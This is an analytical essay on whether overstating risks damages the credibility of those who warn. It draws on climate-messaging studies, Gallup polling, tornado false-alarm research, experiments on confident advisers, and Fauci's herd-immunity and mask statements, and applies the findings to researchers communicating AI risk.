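The Schneider quote usually circulated without the parts that made it less troubling. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) reproduces the version from a Detroit News editorial, which cut the promise to include all doubts, the wish to reduce the risk of disaster, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the final sentence. The cuts left the words "To do that" referring to nothing, but the blog's author found thousands of copies online.

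In 1996, the economist Julian Simon went further, quoting Schneider in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print. In the extract on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate misinformation, Simon introduces Schneider right after claiming that some forecasts are "knowingly exaggerated or false".

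Schneider replied in the newsletter that he had been criticising soundbite journalism and that he rejected the idea that the ends justify the means. He said his critics had left out his two remedies. He wanted scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them.

The full quotation did not satisfy everyone. When the blog Crooked Timber printed it in 2005, the first commenter saw "no substantial differences" from the cut version. Several ClimateSight readers agreed, including one who supported major changes to protect the environment. Another said the biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine had alarmed him so much that he dropped out of school, and that he had distrusted scientific claims about the environment ever since. The free-market energy blog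 MasterResource called Schneider's reasoning a "license to exaggerate" and used it against "far too many climate scientists".

These critics are self-selected, and nobody has measured how many people trusted scientists less because of the quotation. Still, opponents used a single interview against the whole field for decades, and neither a published correction nor the full text stopped them.

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argues in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication* that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they explain their own findings. Schneider, however, argues in his editorial that scientists who stay out of public debate leave others to describe the science, perhaps in ways those scientists dislike.

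### Dire messages and disbelief

*Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, reports the experiment that people cite most often for the idea that alarm causes disbelief. Feinberg and Willer suggested that dire messages threaten some people's belief that the world is just. Climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it, so someone who thinks that people generally get what they deserve may find it easier to doubt the science.

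In their first experiment, Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students then read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the apocalyptic ending.

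The second experiment, as described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had 45 online participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences saying that it often won't. The exercise was meant to temporarily strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. After seeing a frightening message about warming, those given the hopeful sentences were more sceptical.

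With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, almost three times the average effect of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. Only one of the two endings in the first experiment offered solutions, so they also differed in more than tone. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarised the finding as showing that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, dire messages reduced scepticism when they included a solution and increased it when they did not. The original result may therefore have as much to do with efficacy as with alarm.

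Willer and colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. Until there are results from tests of that size, the finding rests on 142 people and should not carry much weight in an argument about how to describe AI risk.

Larger experiments have found little sign that strong climate messages cause disbelief, but also little benefit from making them stronger. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real, and the other added that they agree it is a crisis. The plain message corrected people's ideas about how far scientists agree (*d* = 0.47) and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change (0.10 or less). Adding the word "crisis" had no further effect, good or bad. Both messages worked better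 on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, perhaps because they had more misperceptions to correct.

In 2021 Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart tested how readers responded to news coverage that referred to "climate change", a "climate crisis" or a "climate emergency". The stronger terms had little effect on readers' engagement with the issue, and "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible than "climate change" did. On these results "climate emergency" is a poor choice of term, though the experiment tested only labels, which are much milder than an inflated probability.

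Findings on climate messaging have often failed to replicate. Chris Skurka and his colleagues reported in 2018 that a threatening message about climate change increased people's perception of the risk and their intention to become activists. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample, but the main effects did not reappear. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier work with 3,216 people and found limited evidence for three highly cited strategies.

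Voelkel and colleagues, including Feinberg and Willer, then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. These effects are far smaller than the doubling of public concern that a campaigner might hope for from a stronger headline.

### Paralysis

Voelkel and colleagues found that none of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. Failing to increase donations isn't paralysis, which requires people to do less after hearing a warning than they would have done otherwise.

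The main evidence for paralysis is the drop in tree planting after a negative-emotion message that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested in 63 countries. The message gave scientific facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of news coverage, so it was frightening but not false. Participants could then complete up to eight pages of a screening task, and each page paid for one tree.

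Some of the team drew a strong conclusion from this in an article on the website Resilience. They asked whether shouting that the sky is falling might paralyse people, and wrote that this was "pretty much what we found". In the paper, Vlasceanu and colleagues are more cautious, because the messages that lowered planting also took the longest. Some of the reductions remained after they adjusted for the time each message took. But the experiment did not ask participants whether they felt hopeless, so it can't show whether they planted less because they were paralysed or because they were bored.

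The same experiment provides better evidence of a reaction against the message. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was very low to moderate (up to about 65 on a 100-point scale), the negative message reduced support for climate policies. It still made many of them more willing to share a post with an undramatic fact about eating less meat and dairy. The overall results hide this reaction because they mostly reflect people who already believed in climate change. Participants' average belief was 85.7 before any message.

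### Admitting what scientists don't know

Schneider assumed that caveats reduce the attention a speaker gets. They may also increase trust in the speaker, depending on what the speaker admits. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction about how global warming would raise sea levels. Some people also read a worst case, and others read both a best case and a worst case. Adding both cases increased people's trust in scientists and their acceptance of the prediction, compared with the prediction alone. Adding only the worst case increased neither trust nor acceptance.

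The benefit disappeared when the text with both cases added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Readers seem to have liked uncertainty with stated limits, but not being told that part of the danger had no known limit. This fits what van der Bles and colleagues found about numerical ranges and vague caveats.

Presenting opposing arguments may help too. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a large American experiment, cites a 2023 study in which people saw scientists as more expert when the scientists gave both sides of an argument.

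For someone warning about AI, this favours giving a range such as 3% to 30% over announcing only the frightening end. But many researchers think nobody knows how to put firm limits on the risk from AI, and the storm-surge result suggests that a speaker who says so may lose the trust she gained by giving a range. Readers may also find any range for extinction less convincing than one for sea level, which scientists can measure and model.

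### Forty-eight per cent, then thirty-two

Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether, "thinking about what is said in the news", the seriousness of global warming is generally exaggerated, correct or underestimated. The figures below come from Gallup (2025) for the years through 2025 and from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* for March 2026.

| Year | Exaggerated | Correct | Underestimated |
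|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 31% | 34% | 27% |
| 2006 | 30% | 28% | 38% |
| 2010 | 48% | 24% | 25% |
| 2018 | 33% | 25% | 41% |
| 2019 | 35% | 22% | 42% |
| 2025 | 41% | 20% | 38% |
| 2026 | 32% | 21% | 44% |

After almost three decades of warnings about climate change, the share of Americans who think the news exaggerates the problem is about where it started, while the share who think the news understates it has grown by 17 points. Fewer people call the coverage correct, which Gallup thinks may reflect a general loss of trust in the news media.

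The national figure combines very different views by party. In 2026, 71% of Republicans said that the news exaggerates, compared with 30% of independents and 3% of Democrats. Between 2001 and 2026, the share blaming human pollution for rising temperatures rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans. A separate Pew survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy. That gap had been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew had asked about it.

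We can't tell from the series whether alarming messages caused the Republican figures. Everyone in the country was exposed to some mixture of the same news, so there is no group that heard calmer messages for comparison. The question is also about the news, and someone may think that journalists exaggerate while still trusting the scientists they misquote.

Other influences changed at the same time. The figure peaked in 2010, after months of allegations that scientists had made errors and doctored the temperature record. Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) mentions the allegations as a possible cause, along with a record-breaking cold and snowy winter and growing partisanship. The share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in warming had fallen from 65% to about half in two years. Several inquiries later found no fraud, so if the allegations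 caused that drop, scientists lost credibility over fraud they had not committed.

The fall from 41% to 32% between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be chance, and Gallup suggests it may be a response to the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy. A president who dismisses the problem may persuade some people that others are taking it too lightly, regardless of how scientists phrase their warnings.

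Voelkel and colleagues also found little difference in how their messages affected the two parties, which counts against the idea that alarming messages drove Republicans away from the science and drew Democrats towards it. The parties moved in opposite directions over 25 years, and that split probably owes more to what party leaders and partisan media told their own supporters. But the ten messages were not chosen for being catastrophic, and reading one of them once is different from hearing warnings for decades.

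### Twelve years to do what?

In October 2018, the IPCC published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. In scenarios that achieved this with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. The year 2030 was therefore a milestone toward one target. The report did not predict a catastrophe in that year, and it described the harm as growing with every additional fraction of a degree.

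CNN's headline was "Earth has 12 years to avert climate change catastrophe, warns U.N. report". In January 2019, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said that only someone with the social intelligence of a sea sponge would take this literally. But hyperbole is hard to recognise when it includes a date, and critics did take her literally. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, publicly asked campaigners to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030.

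The 2030 milestone became a deadline and then the date of a predicted disaster, although no one at the IPCC had exaggerated. In 2026, a Miami Herald opinion article quoted the CNN headline as an example of alarmism that "decades of failed doomsday predictions" had not slowed, even though 2030 was still four years away.

Evidence that the deadline made people trust scientists less is hard to find. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming was 33% seven months before the report, 35% five months after it and 37% a year later. Each poll has a margin of error of four points either way, so a difference of less than about six points between two polls could plausibly be due to chance. The six-year rise to 41% in 2025 had other possible causes, and it had disappeared by 2026. The share who said the effects of warming had already begun was 60% in 2018 and 59% in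 2019.

The larger test of the 2030 deadline is still to come. IPCC chair Jim Skea said in October 2025 that the world would almost inevitably pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. People who understood 2030 as the last chance could conclude that it is too late to do anything, and those who expected the world to end by then may decide in 2031 that scientists were wrong. Both conclusions would rest on a misreading of the report, and the IPCC would have difficulty correcting either.

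### The worst case becomes ammunition

Climate researchers use scenarios to explore how much the planet might warm under different assumptions. For more than a decade, the most extreme was RCP8.5, in which coal use roughly quintuples by 2100. In spring 2026, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, scientists preparing the next set of scenarios wrote that emissions that high "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy and the spread of climate policies.

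On 17 May, President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social and claimed that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. He accused Democrats of having used climate activism "to scare Americans", according to Fox News. A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, so scientists can drop it as unlikely without having been wrong about the climate. Trump focused on the worst case, but scientists also dropped the most optimistic scenario, which assumed rapid cuts in emissions from 2020 that never happened, according to The Star's *What Trump’s climate boast leaves out* (2026).

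Many studies and news stories had treated RCP8.5 as where the world was heading, which gave Trump an argument to use against his opponents. In a 2020 *Nature* article, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised colleagues for presenting the scenario as "business as usual". A White House executive order of May 2025, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* reproduces in part, used this criticism. It said that federal agencies had relied on the scenario even though scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading".

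That sentence was hard to answer because it was accurate. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar and long-standing critic of how climate researchers use scenarios, blames scientists for letting the misuse grow. He argues that nobody corrected the early mistakes when it would have been easy. The *Nature* article is a partial answer to this criticism, but it appeared about nine years after the scenario did. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* also accuses climate advocates of "significant exaggeration", citing implausible scenarios and overstated links between warming and particular weather disasters.

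Giving critics ammunition can do damage even if public opinion doesn't change. The 2025 order directly affected how agencies could use a scenario, and that effect didn't depend on voters losing trust in scientists. The surveys from Gallup and Pew, and *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, all took place before Trump's post, so they can't show whether retiring the scenario changed anyone's mind. In the Yale survey, 68% of Americans thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it wasn't.

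Research on backlash can itself be used to discredit climate warnings. The magazine First Things covered Feinberg and Willer's results in an article titled *Global Warming Hysteria* and claimed in the subheading that scientists had admitted hysteria undermined belief in warming. Feinberg and Willer had studied how people react to dire messages and had not found that the messages were hysterical.

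The same thing could happen to a worst-case story about AI. Its author may label it a scenario and give it a 2% chance, but other people can present it as a prediction, and she will look responsible for that if she never objects. Schneider faced this complaint shortly before his death in 2010, in a television discussion that Curry reproduces. An audience member said he had never heard an IPCC scientist tell an environmentalist to use more moderate language. Schneider answered that he had been doing so for 40 years. He blamed the media for presenting only "end of the world" and "good for you", which he considered the two least likely outcomes. He also said that some scientists overstate and others understate.

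He also showed that a scientist can sound alarmed without exaggerating. He said, "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system", and added that this was his personal view, based on his values. Anyone who disagreed could accept his 10% figure and argue about whether the risk was worth taking.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Many climate scientists deny that their field exaggerates. Christophe Cassou, who is helping to draft the next IPCC report, told The Star that scientists "haven't been alarmist at all". In 2013, the historian Keynyn Brysse and her colleagues, including Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, compared earlier projections with later observations. They found that scientists, particularly in IPCC assessments, had underestimated at least some important features of global warming, and that overestimates were less common.

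"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" (2013) argues that climate scientists tend to make cautious predictions rather than alarming ones. It attributes this to the value scientists place on restraint, scepticism and moderation, which leads them to require stronger evidence before publishing a dramatic result. Its examples include predictions about the thinning of the ozone layer over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

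Brysse and her colleagues discussed how the planet responds to greenhouse gases, whereas critics of RCP8.5 discuss how much greenhouse gas people will emit. So the IPCC could have been too cautious about the ice sheets while other people used an emissions scenario that was too extreme. The 2013 argument also relied on selected cases and did not cover what campaigners and headline writers said.

Understatement is a particular problem when listeners discount warnings. Suppose scientists' evidence supports about 100 centimetres of sea-level rise, but they publish a cautious 70. A listener who assumes that scientists exaggerate and takes off a third will plan for 47 centimetres, less than half of what the evidence supports. This doesn't show that the scientists should have announced 150 to offset the discount, because they didn't know they were being too cautious, and if they had known, they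 could have published 100.

Accusations of alarmism may make scientists even more cautious. A scientist who has watched opponents use Schneider's interview for decades has good reason to choose the lower of two defensible figures. One person's exaggeration can therefore distort other people's honest estimates by making them more afraid of sounding alarmist.

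## What a failed forecast or a discovered motive costs

When a speaker overstates a risk, people mainly doubt her competence if the event doesn't happen when she said it would, but they doubt her honesty if they learn that she chose her figure for its effect. Researchers know far more about failed forecasts, because weather forecasters issue thousands of warnings and can check every one.

### Tornado warnings with no tornado

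About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that forecasters can't confirm a tornado at the place and time they named. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should do more harm where false alarms are more common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* by comparing deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local share of warnings that were false alarms. After controlling for other differences, such as how strong each tornado was and how much notice people had, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries where that share was one standard deviation higher.

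Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms did about as much harm as longer notice did good. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less readily to reduce them. Their result is hard to dismiss because it concerns real casualties, but they inferred from those casualties that people had ignored warnings and did not observe it directly.

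Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and looked up the warning record of each person's county. On average, about 87% of the warnings in those counties over the previous five years had been false, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Yet respondents put the share at only 39%, and their guesses had no correlation with the local record, so most people evidently don't keep track of false warnings.

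Neither the county's actual record of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had sheltered or gathered supplies after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Someone who thought 60% of warnings were false alarms had about 17% higher odds of saying they had acted than someone who thought 40% were. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

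When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of it, and 38% said they would second-guess it. They mostly reported relief and gratitude, and were no angrier than during the warning itself.

These are people's own accounts of what they did or would do, sometimes given long after the event. Some answers also suggest complacency. 868 people said they hadn't acted on a warning because a previous experience had suggested they weren't in danger, and 459 said they hadn't believed the alert.

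Other surveys conflict with this one. Lim and colleagues cite work by Trainor and others that found people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although those residents didn't know their county's record either. People could be reacting to particular warnings they remember without estimating the false alarm rate. According to the same review, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to later warnings. Unwarned tornadoes had the same effects, so forecasters can't protect their credibility just by warning less.

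On this evidence, false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable implies. That may not apply to AI campaigners, because false tornado warnings are unusually easy to forgive. Acting on one may mean half an hour in the basement for a family. A company that delayed a profitable product for two years because of a warning about AI would have much more to resent if nothing happened. The Weather Service also has few opponents with a reason to collect its mistakes.

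### Advice that warns too readily

In a laboratory, researchers can set the false-alarm rate themselves. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc describes the task in his 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On each of 60 nights, a student saw a forecast temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting cost $5,000 if the roads froze. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000/5,000, or 20%.

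Most students also received advice from a computer program. For some, the program recommended salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%, which was the best rule. For others, the threshold was 10%, 30% or 40%. The 10% version is like a speaker who raises the alarm when her evidence doesn't justify it. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost, and the table combines both halves.

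| Chance of frost at which the program advised salt | Share of its warnings that were false | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance (1 = no more than students without advice) | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the over-eager program less than the one using the best rule, followed it less and made worse decisions, but the effects were small. Among students who saw only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or cost. Students trusted the program with the 40% threshold most but followed it least, so people can trust a source more without doing what it recommends.

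Showing the chance of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students whose program used the best rule, those who also saw the probability had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. Perfect decisions would have cost $920. Compliance was also higher among students who saw the probability, at 1.20 compared with 1.11. So was trust, though that difference could have been due to chance.

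The experiment understates what repeated failure might do, because the program with the fewest false alarms was wrong in more than half of its warnings and the worst was wrong in about two-thirds, while someone who warns of a catastrophe that never comes has a false-alarm rate of 100%. The probabilities that helped the students were accurate and came from real forecasts. An inflated figure would have led them to salt on nights when it wasn't worthwhile, just as the 10% threshold did.

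### When a confident speaker is wrong

Warnings about AI mostly come from individuals, who, unlike the road-salting program, have reputations to lose and persuade people partly by how sure they sound. Sounding confident is different from making an alarming claim, since someone can be quite certain of a low estimate. But a speaker who thinks the risk is 40% and announces near certainty overstates both the risk and her confidence.

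Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how a mistake affects a confident speaker's credibility. In one of the experiments, as described by The Psychologist, a British magazine, people read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the crash, and now found the hesitant one more credible.

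MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two further experiments that a source's credibility depends on whether her belief was justified. An honest forecaster therefore has a way to recover after a failure, by showing the evidence she had and explaining why it pointed to the wrong year. Someone who deliberately claimed more than she believed has no such defence, because no evidence had persuaded her of the claim.

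Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named a ten-pound range. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. Some were right about each of the first five photographs, and the rest missed by two to four ranges each time. After each answer, the participants learned the true weight. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

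In a second experiment, 377 people did a similar task. Some learned how accurate the adviser had been, some did not, and some could pay to find out.

| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: adviser always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| First experiment: adviser always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second experiment: people couldn't check | 3.54 | 3.20 |

In the first experiment, sounding sure raised a speaker's rating by 0.33 points if she turned out to be right and lowered it by 0.61 if she turned out to be wrong. If she cares only about this rating, sounding sure is therefore worthwhile only when she has at least a 65% chance of being right. People in the second experiment who learned about accuracy for free rewarded confidence less, and their ratings put the threshold at about 81%. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance but calls it nearly certain should expect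 a lower rating than if she had sounded less sure.

The same speaker might still be glad of her confidence. Overconfident advisers lost standing, but they did not lose more influence than hesitant advisers who made the same errors. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved towards the advice, on the scale Yaniv used, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. When people learned the true weights, accurate advisers moved them much further than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), and confidence made no significant difference.

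When people couldn't check the advice, they moved 0.93 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.60 of the way towards a hesitant one, whether or not the advice was any good. Confidence also discouraged checking. Among people who could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, 53% of those with a hesitant adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

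In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) suggest that confident speakers lose trust when they are wrong because they have in effect staked their reputation on the claim. Listeners accept the claim partly because the speaker stands to lose that reputation if it proves false. In three of their experiments, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one not. Participants mostly followed the confident adviser, but after the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the hesitant one more.

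Two of the experiments also compared advisers people had followed for their confidence with advisers they had followed for their competence. When the advice failed, those followed for their confidence lost more trust. This suggests that a failed AI prediction would hurt an obscure campaigner who had won people over by sounding certain more than it would hurt a Nobel laureate they had believed because of his research. The campaigner also has more reason to want a stronger headline, since she has fewer other ways to be believed.

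### Probabilities that seem wrong

A single event can't refute a probability unless the speaker gave 0% or 100%, but listeners treat it as if it can. In three experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018), people read a forecast about a natural hazard and then learned that the unlikely outcome had happened. In one, a volcanologist said that a lava flow was "unlikely" to extend 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both. The lava then went further than that.

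The volcanologist lost some credibility with the 291 participants whichever version they read. He lost the most when the forecast gave the probability only as a word, less when a number followed the word in brackets, and the least when it gave only the number. In the later experiments, on floods and forest fires, a range such as 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a single figure did. Participants who had read a number also thought the forecast had been less incorrect. The format had no consistent effect on what people said they would do next, such as evacuating a city or paying for insurance.

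These results apply most directly to a cautious speaker. A researcher who calls an AI disaster "unlikely" will probably lose more credibility if one happens than a colleague who had said 20%. An advocate of overstatement risks the opposite error, calling an event likely when it then does not happen. Jenkins and colleagues note that in an earlier study, using words or numbers made no difference in that case.

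The emphasis of the wording did affect credibility. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, gave 436 people forecasts about floods. Some read that there was "a good chance" the water would reach a certain distance, and others that it was "not entirely definite". In a pilot study, people had taken these phrases to mean about 80% and 70%. When the water fell short, the expert who had said "a good chance" lost more credibility, because he had drawn attention to the event happening and people judged him by that. The ten-point difference between the phrases may explain a little of the gap, but the team chose phrases as close in meaning as it could manage.

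Numbers are not always safer than words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* confirmed that numbers do less damage when a low forecast seems wrong, but found that words did better when a low forecast proved right and that the format made no difference for high forecasts. It recommends that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving the forecast as a number and supporting the advice with reasons. Schneider did much the same when he gave a 10% figure and said his refusal to run that risk was a personal view. If a researcher followed his example and no catastrophe came, her forecast would not look wrong, and people could still judge her argument on its merits.

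### Fauci and herd immunity

A forecast can fail without anyone suspecting the forecaster's motives. Anthony Fauci's account of the herd-immunity threshold for Covid-19 is the closest documented case of a public figure admitting that he chose a number partly for its effect. Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, gave the public a lower figure than he thought might be needed, whereas an alarmist would have given a higher one.

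Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an infection can no longer spread widely. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. An R₀ of 3 gives 67%, 4 gives 75%, and 6 gives 83%. Nobody knew R₀ for Covid-19 precisely, and the model assumes that people mix evenly and that immune people can't infect others, so an expert could honestly have chosen from a wide range of figures.

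Early in the pandemic, Fauci usually put the herd immunity threshold at 60–70%. By late 2020 he was saying 70–75%, and in December he went up to 85%. He explained the change to the reporter Donald McNeil in *How Much Herd Immunity Is Enough?* (New York Times, 24 December 2020). Fauci said he had raised the figure partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70–75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit."

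He told McNeil that the real range was probably 70–90% but that he was not going to say 90%, because he worried that people would find such a high target discouraging. The same worry about efficacy runs through the research on fear appeals. A few days later he defended himself on CNN, calling the figures estimates and saying that going from 75% to 85% was not a big leap.

In his defense, every figure he gave was uncertain, the later ones fell within the range he believed, and the science had changed as well as the polls. He also volunteered his reasons to a reporter. But anyone who took "70 to 75%" for his best estimate would have been wrong, and he knew that. People who then heard "85%" could not tell whether that was his estimate or another step towards it.

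Within days of the interview, Senator Marco Rubio accused Fauci of distorting the figure and of having lied about masks in March, and presented both as signs that the elite thought the public needed tricking. It is difficult to say how much the interview itself reduced trust in Fauci. Republicans' trust in him had already fallen steeply in polls during 2020, as he and President Trump disagreed in public, and no poll isolates the effect of one newspaper article.

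Rubio's complaint does show that an admitted motive can lead people to reinterpret everything the speaker said before, whereas a false tornado alarm reflects only on that forecast. Fauci had talked about a single number, and Rubio responded by bringing up a different subject from nine months earlier.

### Two readings of the early mask advice

In February and March 2020, American health officials told the public not to wear masks. Jerome Adams, the surgeon general, wrote on Twitter that masks were not effective in protecting the public and people should stop buying them because health workers needed them. On 8 March, Fauci told *60 Minutes* that there was no reason for people to walk around with a mask. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reversed the advice and recommended cloth face coverings.

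The hostile reading is that officials knew masks helped and denied it to save them for hospitals. Adams's message seems to support this, because it is odd to call masks both useless to the public and vital to nurses. So does Fauci's June 2020 interview with the financial news site TheStreet, in which he attributed the early advice to the shortage of protective equipment.

The sympathetic reading is that officials believed what they said and later changed their minds. In early March they did not yet know how often people without symptoms spread the virus, and there was little evidence that cloth masks worked outside hospitals. The World Health Organization gave similar advice until June. A trained nurse who wears a fitted mask near patients all day also gains more from it than a shopper does. The strongest evidence for this reading is an email that Fauci sent on 5 February to Sylvia Burwell,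 a former health secretary who had asked what to do on a trip. He privately advised her against wearing a mask and said that the kind sold in drugstores did little to keep the virus out.

The readings are compatible. Officials may have doubted that masks would help much and let the shortage make them sound surer than they were. The email makes a knowing lie by Fauci unlikely, at least in February, but it is little evidence of how Adams or others chose their words. The dispute is unlikely to end, partly because of the shortage. When officials have a reason to want a belief spread, people who later find it mistaken will suspect that the officials promoted it for that reason.

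A researcher whose warning about AI also helps her cause raise money or pass a law faces something similar. Her best protection is a record like the Burwell email, showing that she told a friend the same thing she told the public. A researcher who deliberately overstates the risk gives up that protection, because her private estimates will contradict her public claims once they come out.

### Openness about drawbacks

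Researchers could test Fauci's dilemma between saying what he thought and encouraging people to take a vaccine. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared open descriptions of a vaccine's good or bad features with vague, reassuring descriptions.

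Telling people openly about the vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

The immediate support lost by disclosing drawbacks is the strongest argument here for shading the truth. A health official who needs people vaccinated this month might reasonably hesitate before listing the side effects. A speaker warning about AI faces a similar choice about facts that weaken the case for acting, such as her own estimate of a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen. Stating that estimate may lose her some signatures on one petition and gain her some trust for the next.

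The comparison has limits. Petersen and colleagues tested reassurance, and nobody has shown that vague alarm affects people in the same way. They also measured answers given soon after people read a message, so they can't tell whether the added trust lasted until people had to decide about something else. And the participants did not learn that anyone had misled them. That makes their loss of trust in the vague speaker more striking, but it leaves open how much further trust falls when a motive comes to light.

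### Warnings that nobody can check

If a weather forecaster says 20% every time she believes 10%, people can eventually notice, because the events she warns of will happen half as often as she says. This takes a long time. Out of 50 such warnings, about five will come true instead of ten, and an honest forecaster would see that few by chance about one time in twenty. There will not be 50 comparable chances for AI to wipe out humanity, so a researcher who announces 20% and believes 10% will never have a track record that shows the exaggeration.

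Overstating a modest probability does little harm to a forecaster's record, but presenting a possibility as a near certainty does a lot once there is an outcome to grade. Forecasters often grade a probability by the squared gap between it and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. On average, exaggerating adds the square of the exaggeration to the score. Someone who believes 10% and says 20% raises their expected score from 0.09 to 0.10, while someone who believes 40% and says 95% raises it from 0.24 to 0.54.

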